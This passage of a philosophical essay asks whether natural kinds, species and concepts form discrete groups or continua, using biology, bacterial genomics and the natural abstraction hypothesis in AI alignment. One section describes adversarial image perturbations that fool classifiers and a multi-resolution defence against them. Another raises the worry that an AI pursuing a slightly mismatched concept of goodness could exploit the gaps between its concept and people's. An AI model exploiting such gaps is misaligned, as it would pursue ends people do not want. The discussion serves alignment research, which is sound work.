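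The argument starts from the common idea that a natural kind is useful to science because its members share a distinctive similarity. There is gradation between two candidate kinds, *A* and *B*, if one can line up individuals from those with mostly *A* properties, through mixtures, to those with mostly *B* properties, and find no obvious dividing line. Buckner calls the gradation transitional if a systematic process such as evolution or learning produces it.

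On this view, where there are many such intermediates, no break in nature makes one standard of similarity better than a slightly different one, so someone who knew all the facts could still dispute where *A* ends. Buckner thinks this is a problem for the easy cases as well as the hard ones, because the same processes produce both.

Buckner then argues that learning resembles evolution. Learning revises what a person knows by small modifications and keeps the ones that work, so we should expect it to produce intermediates between types of concept. Psychologists cannot ignore these intermediates, because they help explain how a novice becomes an expert, just as variation within a population helps explain how species arise.

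The main evidence concerns prototypes, which represent a category by its typical members, and ideal models, which represent it by its best ones. For example, the ideal food to eat on a diet has no calories, though few such foods exist. In 1985 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou tested whether people use ideals for categories tied to a goal, such as restaurants to eat at, and typical features for ordinary categories, such as mammals. Ideals mattered most for the first kind and typical features for the second, but both influenced people's judgements in every kind of category. Later studies found that ideals also influence how tree experts judge trees and how experienced fishermen judge fish.

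### Where the argument goes through

Whether intermediate cases make a standard arbitrary depends on how many there are. Among the greenish warblers sampled in central Siberia, one could move the line between the two clusters a long way and reclassify only one bird. Buckner grants that gradation comes in degrees, and that it matters more when intermediate cases are numerous or important. But if so, hard cases do not automatically undermine easy ones, even if the same processes produced both.

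A learner faced with a smooth series also need not divide it. Someone studying gears can keep track of temperature without deciding where "hot" begins. Buckner similarly recommends that psychologists try to predict how people categorise things from variables such as how much experience they have pursuing a particular goal. Such variables could be separate concepts in the sense the discreteness claim requires, even though the cases they describe form a continuum.

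Buckner's conclusion is also about the general category of concepts and its main types. He explicitly sets aside whether a particular concept, such as "chimpanzee", picks out a natural kind. The difference is a bit like that between asking whether "species" has a natural threshold and asking whether blackbirds are a separate group.

The evidence about learning bears more directly on particular concepts than Buckner's conclusion does. If a forester's concept of a tree changes slightly with each year of work, the forester has held a long series of slightly different concepts. Two foresters with different amounts of experience may, at the same time, hold concepts that are almost but not quite the same.

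A plausible mechanism for this is that people who often have to tell two categories apart tend to exaggerate the differences between them, because this reduces their mistakes. How far a representation moves, and in which direction, depends on which comparisons a person makes most often. A birdwatcher who spends half the time separating greenish warblers from a similar species might picture the greenish warbler slightly differently from one who spends a quarter of the time on it, even though the two species would become more distinct in both birdwatchers' minds.

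Defenders of the discreteness claim can reply that people's knowledge of trees can change without changing which concept they have. Wentworth says this about the discovery that wood is made of cells, and one of Buckner's examples supports it. Medical students diagnose from a few obvious signs, more advanced students reason from anatomy and physiology, and experienced physicians use specialised clinical concepts that novices do not know. Buckner argues that the change across these stages is gradual, because the experts' concepts are compressed versions of reasoning that they once did explicitly. But he also points out that all three groups sort patients into the same categories, such as diabetes, stroke and heart disease. Perhaps they have one concept of diabetes and increasingly good ways of recognising it.

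This reply is weaker when experience leads people in different directions. American bird experts and Itza Maya foragers, for example, have different ideals for birds, which seem to reflect the tasks they specialise in. If more experience moves two people's concepts further apart, those concepts are probably not both approaching a single correct one.

The warning about the speciation continuum applies here too. Comparisons of novices with experts usually involve different people, so a smooth series across the group does not show that each person changed smoothly. Similarly, a group's answers could reflect a mixture of typical and ideal features even if each member relied on only one kind. However, Buckner cites research on expert judgement in which people gradually fitted more sophisticated rules to past cases, and he finds no evidence that learners suddenly switch from one kind of rule to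 another.

Buckner leaves open whether concepts that differ on the surface have a simpler, common explanation. Some computer models use a single mechanism that reduces prediction errors. It emphasises typical features after little practice and ideal ones after repeated comparisons. If people learn this way, the mechanism would provide that common explanation. Buckner doubts that it would be complete, because experts also acquire new ways of learning. Chess grandmasters, for instance, remember whole positions and sequences of moves, while novices struggle to remember the moves one by one.

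### Palettes and blends

The palette argument suggests that concepts would vary even if everyone had finished learning. In the photograph of the dog, each of the 100 colours represents about 655 pixels. The colour that minimises squared error for a group of pixels is their average. If ten pixels in a group become 60 units brighter, on a scale from 0 to 255, the average rises by about 0.9 units. Nearly any change to the photograph will therefore change the palette a little, as will using a cruder algorithm that picks colours one at a time.

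Wentworth replies that these differences are only slight, but this gives up the strictest version of the claim, which is that no other natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to the concept of a tree. The approximate version that Erik and colleagues describe remains. Whether it is good enough depends on how small the ambiguity around each concept is compared with the distance to the next one, which the clustering argument does not establish.

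*Abstractions are not Natural* suggests that for any concept one observer forms, one could design another observer that looks at the same world through different senses and fails to form it. An observer with no colour vision has no concept of blue, which is consistent with concepts being discrete. But two observers whose eyes respond to slightly different wavelengths might divide blue from green in slightly different places.

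In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) describes an early scientist who wants to predict the speed of a sled. Billions of things could affect the speed, but perhaps a dozen are enough to predict it. One reader of the post distinguished the conclusion that useful short summaries exist from the conclusion that each thing has only one such summary. The sled example supports the first conclusion, but the reader noted that competing schools of thought within a science are evidence against the second.

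Another comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* explains why a short summary might depend on what the learner wants. The learner's goals do not affect the best way to compress a summary that keeps everything, but they do affect what a shorter summary should leave out. The commenter asked how much predictive power a learner gains from each extra bit of summary. If the gains come in a few large steps, most learners will probably stop at one of them, but if the gains come smoothly, learners with slightly different capacities may stop at slightly different places.

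A learner who can keep only one number can have a good reason to blend two quantities. Suppose someone wants to know only how fast a gear is wearing out. If wear depends on both temperature *T* and speed *ω*, the best single number is some combination *aT* + *bω*, where the right values of *a* and *b* depend on the metal. People maintaining gears made of different alloys would therefore use slightly different combinations. Wind chill similarly combines air temperature and wind speed, because both affect how fast exposed skin loses heat, and weather services have used more than one formula for it.

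This does not make temperature any less natural. People who use wind chill also have separate concepts of temperature and wind speed, which help them predict many other things. But it suggests that blends survive where one purpose matters enough to deserve its own concept. Legal concepts can be like this. American law traditionally held that a landowner also owned everything above the land, without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, the law changed so that landowners could not forbid flights overhead. A rule that ended ownership at a fixed height could have set it at many slightly different heights.

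### How many abstractions are near "human values"?

The number of near-copies of a concept matters most to alignment researchers when they want an AI system to aim at that concept. Erik and colleagues think that if human values were a natural abstraction that most AI systems learned, even quite simple alignment methods might work, since people would mainly need to direct the system towards a concept it already had.

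In *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, a series of short posts, Steiner (2022) objects that there may be too many natural abstractions for this plan to work. People describe one another in several ways, using different basic concepts in different situations, and more than one of the resulting abstractions is called "human values". The plan fails if none of them is natural, but if one is, Steiner sees little reason to think that the others are not, and they may even form a continuum. The structure of the world would then rule out most of the wrong concepts, but people would need to choose their examples more carefully and have higher standards for telling good results from bad.

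Concepts could still be discrete if there were many candidate concepts, as long as the candidates were separate, just as the biological and ecological species concepts can both be natural. A few well-chosen examples could then pick out the right candidate, whereas if the candidates formed a continuum, those examples could only narrow the range.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. An abstraction is more natural if more learning algorithms favour it, especially efficient ones, and if it is easier to locate in most efficient models of the world. AI systems should tend to use the most natural candidate. The post tentatively suggests that this candidate is a minimal model of what different accounts of good human values have in common.

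One commenter thought this conceded Steiner's point, because AI systems would then learn a concept other than the values people want them to pursue. The author replied that the minimal model would be safe to pursue anyway, but gave no argument for this. The ranking is also a problem if naturalness varies smoothly, because several neighbouring candidates may be almost equally natural, and small differences between learners could decide which comes first.

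Wentworth's position is more limited than the view Steiner criticizes. In 2021 he described the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, as natural abstractions and called them the inputs to human values. He later gave a probability of at least 85% that this and the wider hypothesis that natural abstractions exist are both true. He was less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. Another participant similarly contrasted trees with justice. People's idea of justice probably depends on social instincts with a long and complicated evolutionary history, so someone who studied only the situations it applies to might not arrive at the same idea.

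Two people can share a concept of liberty and a concept of security and still disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. They disagree about weights, which can vary continuously. In this respect, a person's values are more like the blend *aT* + *bω* than the temperature of the gear. Erik and colleagues argue that shared concepts would still be useful, because AI systems would at least have simple internal representations of many of the things people care about, which should make the systems easier to interpret. People would still need another way to convey the weights.

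## The view that it depends on purposes or on mechanisms

Two positions lie between these. Pluralists think the same things can be classified in several equally good ways, and that people's purposes decide which one to use. Other philosophers think a category is as distinct from others as the mechanism that holds its members' traits together is, regardless of what people use the category for.

### Several good classifications of the same organisms

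In 1984 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that species are sets of organisms linked by biologically interesting relations, and that more than one relation can be interesting. One of his examples is an all-female whiptail lizard that reproduces without mating and arose when two sexual species hybridised. Suppose all these lizards died out and the same two species hybridised again, producing lizards with the same genetic make-up. A biologist interested in shared structure would put the old and new lizards in one species, but one interested in ancestry would have to put them in two, because the new lizards do not descend from the old ones.

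Marc Ereshefsky, another pluralist, stressed that two classifications can cut across each other, so that neither is a finer version of the other. In a simplified case, populations A and B interbreed, while C split off from B and can no longer breed with either. A and B are one species and C is another if species are defined by interbreeding, but B belongs with C if they are defined by descent, since B and C share a more recent ancestor than either shares with A. Ereshefsky concluded that "species" does not name a single category, and that biologists would do better with a separate term for each type of group.

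John Dupré extends pluralism to everyday categories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), his "promiscuous realism" holds that there are countless legitimate ways to sort the world into kinds, all based on real properties. A florist counts calla lilies as lilies, a botanist places them outside the genus *Lilium*, and neither is mistaken.

Dupré (1999), in *On the Impossibility of a Monistic Account*, explains how gaps between groups of organisms help determine how finely to classify them. A good classification conveys a lot of information about each organism, but every finer division makes the system harder to learn and use. If organisms varied continuously, no level of detail would be clearly best. But in many groups, the gaps at one level are much wider than any below it, so it makes sense to stop there. Blackberries and their relatives vary a great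 deal without dividing into clear types, and Dupré doubts that biologists could ever agree on how to divide them into species.

Even clear gaps may not match the pattern of gene flow. They don't in the oaks, or in some well-defined species whose scattered populations exchange almost no genes. The biologist Alan Templeton therefore distinguished being able to exchange genes from sharing a niche. A species with scattered populations stays whole when grouped by niche, though it would be split if grouped by gene exchange.

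Some critics worry that biologists with different species concepts would not understand one another. Dupré would keep one general-purpose classification and use the word "species" only for its basic units, even if their theoretical basis is mixed. People who study evolutionary history could use a specialised system alongside it.

A harder objection is that if the categories depend on our purposes, they no longer seem to belong to the world. Stanford (1995), in *For Pluralism and Against Realism About Species*, accepts pluralism and draws roughly this conclusion, treating species as divisions that biologists make to suit what they want to explain at a particular time. Kitcher and Dupré can answer that biologists' interests only determine which relations they classify by, and that the relations themselves, such as two lizards' shared ancestry, exist regardless of those interests.

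Wilson (1996) points out in *Promiscuous Realism* that Dupré's main arguments all come from debates about species, which may be an unusual case. But even atoms allow two good classifications. Argon-40, potassium-40 and calcium-40 have different numbers of protons, so they belong to three elements. They also have the same total number of protons and neutrons, and physicists group them together when studying types of radioactive decay that leave this total unchanged. Both classifications have sharp boundaries, and they group atoms in very different ways.

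Pluralism is therefore compatible with the discreteness claim if the purposes that matter are few and distinct. It is harder to reconcile with the claim if purposes vary by degrees, because each slightly different purpose might need a slightly different category. The rank of species may be such a case. Mallet and colleagues suggest that biologists could agree on a standard for it, as people agreed on the metre and the kilogram. The metre could easily have been a little longer, but this does not make length an arbitrary concept. Similarly, the amount of reproductive isolation that makes two species could be a convention even if reproductive isolation itself is a natural abstraction.

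### Kinds held together by a mechanism

The philosopher Richard Boyd developed the main account of property cluster kinds. Such a kind has a set of traits that often occur together, though no single trait is essential. They must occur together either because some of the traits make the others more likely or because an underlying mechanism tends to produce them all. A mallard that has lost a leg is still a mallard, because it came from the same processes of inheritance and development that normally give mallards two legs. Snow, milk and paper are all white, but no mechanism links their whiteness to other shared traits, so white things do not form a kind.

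Buckner points out that the mechanism need not be inside the members of a kind. Some harmless animals mimic a bad-tasting species only poorly. One study suggested that this may be because quirks in how predators generalise from one meal to the next could make a poor copy more effective than a good one.

Boyd accepted that these mechanisms work imperfectly. Some things may have only half of a kind's traits, and there may be no fact about whether they belong to it. Brian Ellis set a stricter standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that one natural kind cannot change smoothly into another, because people would then have to draw the line between them. The chemical elements meet this standard because, for example, no atom has a number of protons between chlorine's 17 and argon's 18.

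Species may well fail Ellis's test, since some living species produce fertile hybrids and all species had ancestors that changed gradually. John Locke reasoned similarly in the seventeenth century. He expected "chasms" between genuine species but thought observation showed only smooth gradations, so he concluded that the species people recognise are conventional.

Ellis's requirement is stricter than the discreteness claim in that it rules out even a few intermediates if they form a smooth series. But it applies only to kinds of thing, so it is irrelevant to quantities such as temperature.

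The usual complaint about property clusters is that they do not provide the boundaries at sharp breaks in nature that people expect of natural kinds. *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems* (Serpico and Guala, 2025) notes that philosophers generally prefer the cluster view to one based on essences, despite this worry. Serpico and Guala treat kinds as systems that return to their path of change after a disturbance, as an embryo does when it recovers from a small injury and still grows into a normal adult.

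How serious the complaint is depends on a distinction Buckner draws between cases where only the visible traits vary gradually and cases where the mechanisms do too. For example, large studies have found no break between ordinary unhappiness and depression. If one mechanism produces both but operates more strongly in some people, psychologists could measure its strength without dividing people into two kinds. If the mechanisms themselves change gradually from case to case, there may be no natural place to divide them either.

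Defenders of property clusters can reply that being a kind is a matter of degree. A barrier that blocks 99% of gene flow between two populations keeps their traits much more distinct than one that blocks 20%. This seems right, but then a mechanism can explain why two groups are fairly separate without determining how separate they must be to count as two kinds.

Another problem is that members of one species can look very different from each other, as female *Papilio dardanus* swallowtails do. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* defines co-occurrence in terms of information theory to address this. One trait can be informative about another even if many members have neither. For instance, a mallard with a green head probably has curled tail feathers too, although females usually have neither. This definition makes property clusters more like natural latents, which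 also depend on information that different parts share.

Purposes can still influence which mechanism people use to draw a boundary. Buckner describes the philosopher Carl Craver's work on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Researchers can describe the hippocampus with pictures of its anatomy, a diagram of how information flows through it, or a computational model. What counts as memory is wider or narrower depending on which description they use. Someone who wants the mechanism to settle the boundary must therefore first decide how abstractly to describe the mechanism.

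### Goals and concepts in AI systems

*Abstractions are not Natural* gives an AI version of the argument from purposes. Two systems play a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. They see the same grid, can flip the same pixels and must keep their programs short. The first scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The second scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle 4-by-4 square. The first would probably form concepts of the two halves, while the second would probably form concepts of the rim and the middle.

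These classifications are independent of each other. Each half contains 18 pixels, ten of them on the rim, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim.

A defender of natural abstractions replied that a narrow system may use only some of the natural concepts available, but that a general-purpose one would need enormous amounts of computation or data to do without the rest. The defender accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals failed to converge on the same concepts. Another commenter noted that if both systems played on the same board, each would have a reason to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves.

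The game could also produce nearly identical concepts. On a grid with 1,000 rows, a designer could put the scoring line at any row, and systems scored at neighbouring rows would need slightly different concepts of "the top part". The researcher Alex Altair had suggested that small changes to a system's goals might change its concepts only slightly, and that large changes to its concepts would require vastly different goals. This would make concepts stable but not necessarily discrete, because many small changes in goals could still produce a long series of slightly different concepts.

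### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* is closer to the mechanism view, but the mechanism is learning rather than inheritance and development. On this hypothesis, learners form similar concepts when they have similar data and face similar pressures. The most widely shared pressure is to save memory and computation. Describing every atom in an apple would take about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, while treating the apple as a single object often takes only a few, such as its position and momentum. Almost any learner would benefit from this simplification, but other concepts may depend on how a particular learner is built.

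The post's main example is image classifiers, networks that learn to name what a picture shows. They label most photographs of apples as people do. Yet an attacker can add noise that people barely notice and make a classifier label an apple as a toaster with high confidence. Classifiers' labels also differ from people's when someone adjusts an image to maximize the network's score for "apple".

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to prevent such attacks by giving a network copies of each picture at several resolutions and requiring consistent answers across them. According to the post, the attacks that still worked made changes that people could understand. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the cloud's white pixels as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes.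 The post concludes that networks trained on internet images converge on human-like concepts of mountains and elephants, but only if something in their design makes them treat objects similarly at different scales.

Later work weakened this example. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found the defence less robust than its inventors had claimed. Fort responded in 2025 with a note on implementation errors in recent attacks on such networks. If an attacker can still fool such a network with changes that mean nothing to us, its concept of a mountain differs from ours, even if it is closer to ours than an ordinary classifier's is.

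How close two concepts are depends on which cases one counts. An ordinary classifier's concept of an apple is almost the same as the human one on photographs, but the two may be very different across all possible arrangements of pixels. For people who want to rely on an AI system's concepts, the relevant cases include any that the system might itself bring about.

One commenter proposed a more precise definition of convergence. Suppose there are *N* possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no label, and training fixes the labels of *n* of them. Then 2^(*N* − *n*) labellings fit the training data equally well. Under this definition, two learners converge if they choose the same small set of these labellings. One could test this by training one learner on another's answers and checking whether the two also agree on new inputs.

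Other commenters were unsure how the hypothesis differs from natural abstraction. According to the post, work on natural abstractions often combines the claim that the world supports short summaries useful in many contexts with the claim that many learners converge on them. Agreement among similar learners supports the second claim but does not show that the summaries are features of the world.

A supporter of the natural abstraction hypothesis replied that the pressures it assumes, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are shared by nearly all learners. If learners needed to share further pressures, the hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting. The disagreement is mostly about whether those two pressures are enough to make learners converge on the same concepts. The image classifiers are not a very good test of this, because they were trained on one narrow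 task and defenders of the hypothesis expect convergence mainly among more general learners.

The post's author cares about this mainly because of its implications for moral concepts. Some people think Claude Opus 3, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, shows that training can find a general and perhaps natural concept of goodness. But if the model's concept matches people's only in familiar situations, a system that pursued that concept very hard might exploit the differences, as an attacker does with images. The author does not know which is the case. One commenter thought that human cultures might share ideas of goodness because people evolved as social primates, and that intelligent colony-dwelling insects might not share them.

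### Does the choice of description depend on the observer?

Another critic argued in 2026 that even the standard examples from physics depend on choices that observers could make differently. To describe a gas by its entropy, physicists have to coarse-grain, that is, treat many arrangements of its particles as one state. Suppose a partition separates one mole each of two isotopes of a gas, at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, an observer who can distinguish the isotopes calculates that the entropy rises by 2*R* ln 2, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin, where *R* is the gas constant. An observer who cannot distinguish them calculates no change. Each calculation is correct for the quantities that the observer can measure and control.

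Wentworth, by contrast, thinks that energy, volume and the number of particles summarise everything useful for predicting the state of a gas after a short time, whatever kind of mind observes it. The isotopes add one more quantity that an observer may or may not track. Observers can therefore choose between two separate descriptions, which is a form of pluralism but not a continuum.

Some choices in coarse-graining are continuous. For example, physicists can divide the particles' possible positions and momenta into slightly larger or smaller cells. As long as the cells are small and the number of particles is fixed, changing the cell size only adds a constant to the entropy. The resulting near-copies differ only in their labels and predict the same changes in entropy.

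The critic also offers a simpler explanation for why current AI systems learn similar concepts: they all learn from photographs, text and code that people produced. More varied data would only partly solve this problem, because satellite images and medical scans also come from instruments that people designed to measure what interested them. Agreement among these systems is therefore limited evidence about which concepts a learner with very different instruments would learn.

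### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about whether there are gaps between the items. Coyne and Mallet largely agree that there are gaps between species living in the same place, while Dupré expects clear gaps in only some groups of organisms. People can investigate this by measuring more organisms, though they must first decide which traits to measure.

These writers also disagree about how intermediates affect a category's standing. Ellis holds that if one category shades smoothly into another, neither is a natural kind. Buckner thinks the boundary is more arbitrary the more numerous or important the intermediates are. Boyd's account allows intermediates as long as a mechanism keeps most of the traits together, and Wentworth's claim about concepts is also compatible with them.

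Mallet and colleagues say that taxonomists try to follow natural fault lines, so that different observers can recover roughly the same groups, but that the same organisms can be classified in a virtually infinite number of ways. Pluralists would expect classifiers to agree mainly when they have similar purposes, and *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts agreement among learners with similar data and pressures. Agreement is therefore more informative when the classifiers differ in purposes, data and pressures.

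Even complete agreement would not show whether the separateness comes from the world or from the learners. Wentworth emphasises the world, and Stanford emphasises the interests of biologists. Boyd thought that natural kinds depend on both, as something that "we and the world jointly legislate". To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to study learners that share a world but little else. This is difficult because the available AI systems have learned largely from people's writing and photographs.

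## Whether organisms fall into separate groups, and what keeps them apart

Both sides of the argument over whether organisms fall into separate groups can find good examples, such as blackbirds and starlings, which are easy to tell apart, or the many brambles that are not. Surveys of many kinds of organisms give a better idea of how common clear gaps are.

### Clusters in plants and animals

In *The nature of plant species*, Rieseberg, Wood and Baack (2006) gathered 218 studies in which taxonomists had measured plants or animals from several populations of each species and used statistics to look for clusters. They counted only clusters that did not overlap and ignored any that appeared only under discriminant analysis, which gives most weight to the traits people already think separate the species.

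Among genera with at least five named species, 83% of the 30 plant genera and 88% of the nine animal genera contained discrete clusters in form. But only about 53% of named plant species and 52% of named animal species matched one cluster exactly. In 87% of the mismatches, taxonomists had divided one cluster into several species.

The match may be better in a typical genus, because taxonomists tend to use these methods on groups already known to be hard to classify. About 13% of the plant studies dealt with groups that produce seeds asexually, compared with the under 1% expected if genera had been picked at random. But a more recent study, *An integrative genomic and phenomic analysis* (Jacobs, Grundler and colleagues, 2021), also found a poor match. It examined hundreds of wild plants in *Escallonia*, a genus with 40 named species, and the names fitted neither the variation in form nor the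 variation in genes well.

Rieseberg and colleagues also tested whether species and clusters were reproductively separate. They divided the success of crosses between two species or clusters by the average success of crosses within them. If 80% of the offspring are viable and fertile when both parents belong to the same species, and 40% are when the parents belong to different species, this index is 0.5. A species or cluster counted as reproductively independent if its index was significantly reduced with every relative tested, which typically meant below 0.8. In 37 groups of plants with both kinds of data, 71% of named species and 75% of clusters met this criterion.

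In a larger sample, an average of 70% of species passed across 114 plant genera, but only 39% across 170 animal genera, and birds had the lowest rate. This is surprising, because birds are among Coyne's clearest examples of discrete groups. The likely reason is that the index covers only what happens after mating, whereas many animals stay apart by choosing mates of their own kind. A species that rarely hybridizes can therefore be quite distinct even if its hybrids are fertile.

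Strongly isolated plant groups tended to be more distinct in form. But average isolation accounted for only 22% of the variation in how well named species matched clusters, so either other causes matter a good deal or the index is a poor measure of isolation. Rieseberg and colleagues accept that the index is fairly crude.

### The gap between bacterial genomes

Bacteria reproduce by dividing and pick up DNA from one another only irregularly, sometimes from distant relatives, which could blur any groups they form. In *High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries* (2018), Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues compared about 90,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms without nuclei. For each pair of genomes, they estimated average nucleotide identity, the percentage of DNA letters that match in their shared genes.

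Only 0.2% of about 8 billion comparisons gave an identity between 83% and 95%. Most pairs were less similar than that, but a separate peak above 95% corresponded closely to named species. Of the pairs with the same species name, 98.5% were at least 95% identical. Of the pairs at least 95% identical, 93.1% had the same name, and most of the exceptions paired *E. coli* with *Shigella*, whose separate names are a well-known anomaly.

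Murray, Gao and Wu (2021), in *Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species*, argue that uneven sampling could have produced this pattern. They simulated a family tree of 3,000 genomes in which lineages split at a constant rate, so that diversity was continuous. Only 0.11% of pairs fell between 83% and 95%, an even smaller share than in the real data. Each genome has a few close relatives and many distant ones, so intermediate pairs are rare whether or not there is a gap.

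At first, the simulation had no peak above 95%. One appeared when Murray and colleagues sampled 30 of the 3,000 lineages twice, so that each of the 30 contributed two nearly identical genomes. Real databases also contain near-duplicates, because laboratories repeatedly sequence medically important strains.

Murray and colleagues then took two genomes from each of 397 well-sampled species. The peak appeared when they chose the pairs at random, but flattened when they chose the two least similar genomes in each species. Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues (2021) replied that this choice is biased too, and that a few misnamed or contaminated genomes could make a species look far more varied than it is. This seems right, because even a tight cluster with a few outliers would look spread out if you examined only the outliers.

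Genomes from a database can't show what the database leaves out, however they are chosen, so DNA taken directly from the environment is better evidence. Researchers can sequence the DNA fragments in a sample of sea water, match them to one reference genome and count how many match at each level of identity. Both rare and common organisms contribute fragments. Rodriguez-R and colleagues report that in the great majority of these comparisons, few fragments are between 85% and 95% identical to the reference.

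Olm, Crits-Christoph and colleagues (2020), in *Consistent Metagenome-Derived Metrics Verify and Delineate Bacterial Species Boundaries*, compared whole genomes that researchers had pieced together from such fragments. The samples came from the faeces of 160 premature infants, the oceans and meadow soil. All three sets had a gap near 95%, and it was clearer than among the mostly laboratory-grown strains in a public database. We would expect the opposite if growing bacteria in laboratories had created the gap. Murray and colleagues point out that assembled genomes over-represent common strains, but this does not apply to counts of individual fragments.

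The evidence for gaps is therefore stronger than the evidence for a universal line at 95%. Rodriguez-R and colleagues say that intermediates are rare rather than absent and that the threshold varies. It is about 90–92% for some marine groups, while members of the anthrax species are more than 99% identical to one another. *Promiscuous and genome-wide recombination underlies the sequence-discrete species of the SAR11 lineage*, a study of 105 single cells of a common ocean bacterium, reports a gap between about 86% and 91%. Members of one species can be only 91% identical, so a fixed 95% rule would split some clusters.

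The gap can also depend on how large an area one samples. Rodriguez-R and colleagues describe marine archaea in which each depth is normally home to one distinct population. If researchers took one genome from each depth, identities would range from 89% to nearly 100%, and the populations would look like a continuum. Coyne's point about birds in a forest seems to apply here too. But *Geographic population structure and distinct intra-population dynamics of globally abundant freshwater bacteria* reports species that stayed discrete even when samples from different continents were combined.

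There is a second, narrower gap within bacterial species. *An ANI gap within bacterial species* examined 18,123 complete genomes from 330 species. If identities above 96% had been spread evenly, about 642,000 pairs of genomes would have been between 99.2% and 99.8% identical, but there were only about 236,000. Repeated sequencing of the same strains may explain some of the shortfall. If both gaps are real, microbiologists have reason to use two concepts, one for each level, but the gaps do not determine which level should be called "species".

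No single threshold of genomic identity separates species across plants, animals and other organisms with nuclei. According to *Genomic divergence across the tree of life*, few well-sampled orders, or even genera, have one identity value that consistently marks species boundaries. In some species, the reference genome is closer to that of a sister species than to other genomes from its own species.

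### The range in which gene flow stops

These surveys looked for gaps between individuals or genomes. Roux, Fraïsse and colleagues (2016), in *Shedding Light on the Grey Zone of Speciation along a Continuum*, instead compared pairs of populations to find out how different two can become before they stop exchanging genes. They used 61 pairs of animal populations or species, chosen for their variety, not for being hard to classify.

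They measured each pair's net divergence, which is the share of DNA positions at which the two populations differ, minus the variation within each population. They used only positions where a change does not alter a protein. To find out whether the two populations still exchanged genes, they simulated many possible histories, some with current gene flow and some without, and checked which produced data most like the real data. When they tested the method on simulated populations that were still exchanging genes, it misclassified only about 0.1% of cases as having no current gene flow.

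| Net divergence | Pairs | Genes still flowing | Unclear | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Above 2% | 27 | 0 | 4 | 23 |

Roux and colleagues call the middle range the grey zone. According to *Genome study reveals 'gray zone' of animals transitioning from one species* (2016), it includes types of gorilla, mussel, earthworm, butterfly and mosquito. In all seven grey-zone pairs that still exchanged genes, some parts of the genome crossed between the populations more easily than others. There may be no single answer to whether two populations have separated, because they can be separate at some genes and not others.

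The limits of the grey zone did not seem to depend on the animals' ecology or way of life. The result gives an estimate of how wide the disputed range is, but not a natural threshold for species, since two pairs with the same divergence can differ in whether they exchange genes. Only 12 of the 61 pairs fell within that range. Biologists who disagreed over whether to set the threshold at 0.1% or 0.2%, or at 5% or 6%, would be arguing about populations whose gene flow is mostly clear.

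The range is different in plants. *Rapid establishment of species barriers in plants compared with that in animals* (Monnet, Postel and Touzet, 2025) found that plants exchange fewer genes than animals at the same level of divergence, which suggests that barriers arise faster in plants. This goes against a long tradition in which zoologists followed Mayr in regarding hybrids as rare and unproductive, while botanists thought species regularly exchanged genes (Brandvain, 2025, *Gene flow stops sooner in plants than in animals*).

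The result agrees with the crossing experiments that Rieseberg and colleagues collected, in which plant species were more often reproductively independent than animal species. Brandvain notes that the earlier survey did not account for how long ago the species had diverged, so its plant species might have been more distantly related to each other than its animal species were. Monnet and colleagues rule out that explanation by comparing plants and animals at the same level of divergence.

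### How one population can split into several

It is not obvious why populations that separate gradually should have gaps between them. Coyne and Orr's explanation begins with populations that live apart. But Higgs and Derrida (1991), in *Stochastic models for species formation in evolving populations*, showed that a population can split without a geographical barrier as long as individuals mate only with others that are genetically similar. This can happen even if no set of genes has an advantage over another.

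In the model, a genome is a long string of sites, each in one of two states. The population has *M* members in every generation. Each new individual has one parent picked at random and a second whose genome differs from the first parent's by less than a fixed limit. The offspring gets each site from either parent at random, and each site then has a small probability *μ* of switching state.

Suppose first that there is no limit on mating, and let *d* be the share of sites at which two typical individuals differ. Mutation increases *d*, because a change in either individual can turn a match into a difference, though it occasionally does the reverse. Shared ancestry reduces it, because two offspring have a 1 in *M* chance of inheriting a site from the same parent. The change in each generation is approximately

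Δ*d* = 2*μ*(1 − 2*d*) − *d* / *M*

These two effects balance when

*d* = 2*μM* / (1 + 4*μM*)

In a population of 1,000 with a mutation probability of 1 in 4,000, two individuals typically end up differing at 25% of their sites. If the genome is long, nearly all pairs are close to this figure. Preventing mating between individuals that differ at more than 30% of their sites would then have almost no effect, because nearly all pairs could still mate.

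Now suppose the limit is 20% and everyone starts out identical. Mutations accumulate, and the typical difference rises towards 25%. At first, when two dissimilar individuals mate, their offspring are about halfway between them, which keeps the population together. Once differences reach 20%, the most dissimilar individuals can no longer mate and produce these intermediates. Some individuals can still mate with both sides, but sooner or later their line dies out by chance. The groups on either side cannot replace them, because those groups cannot interbreed with each other.

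The two groups keep diverging until they differ at about half of their sites, as two random strings would. Each group is smaller than the original population, so its members typically differ less from one another. In a group of 500, the typical difference is about 17%, which is below the limit, so the group does not split. A group that grows beyond about 670 members will tend to split again, while a small one may die out by chance. Higgs and Derrida (1992) describe the long-run result as a steady state in which species continually appear and go extinct.

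A limit of 21% would have produced gaps just as a limit of 20% did, so a rule that could have been slightly different can still create groups that anyone could recognise. But the model assumes that overall genetic similarity determines who can mate, which is only roughly true. In the grey zone, some pairs of populations exchange genes while others that are equally different do not.

### Recombination in bacteria

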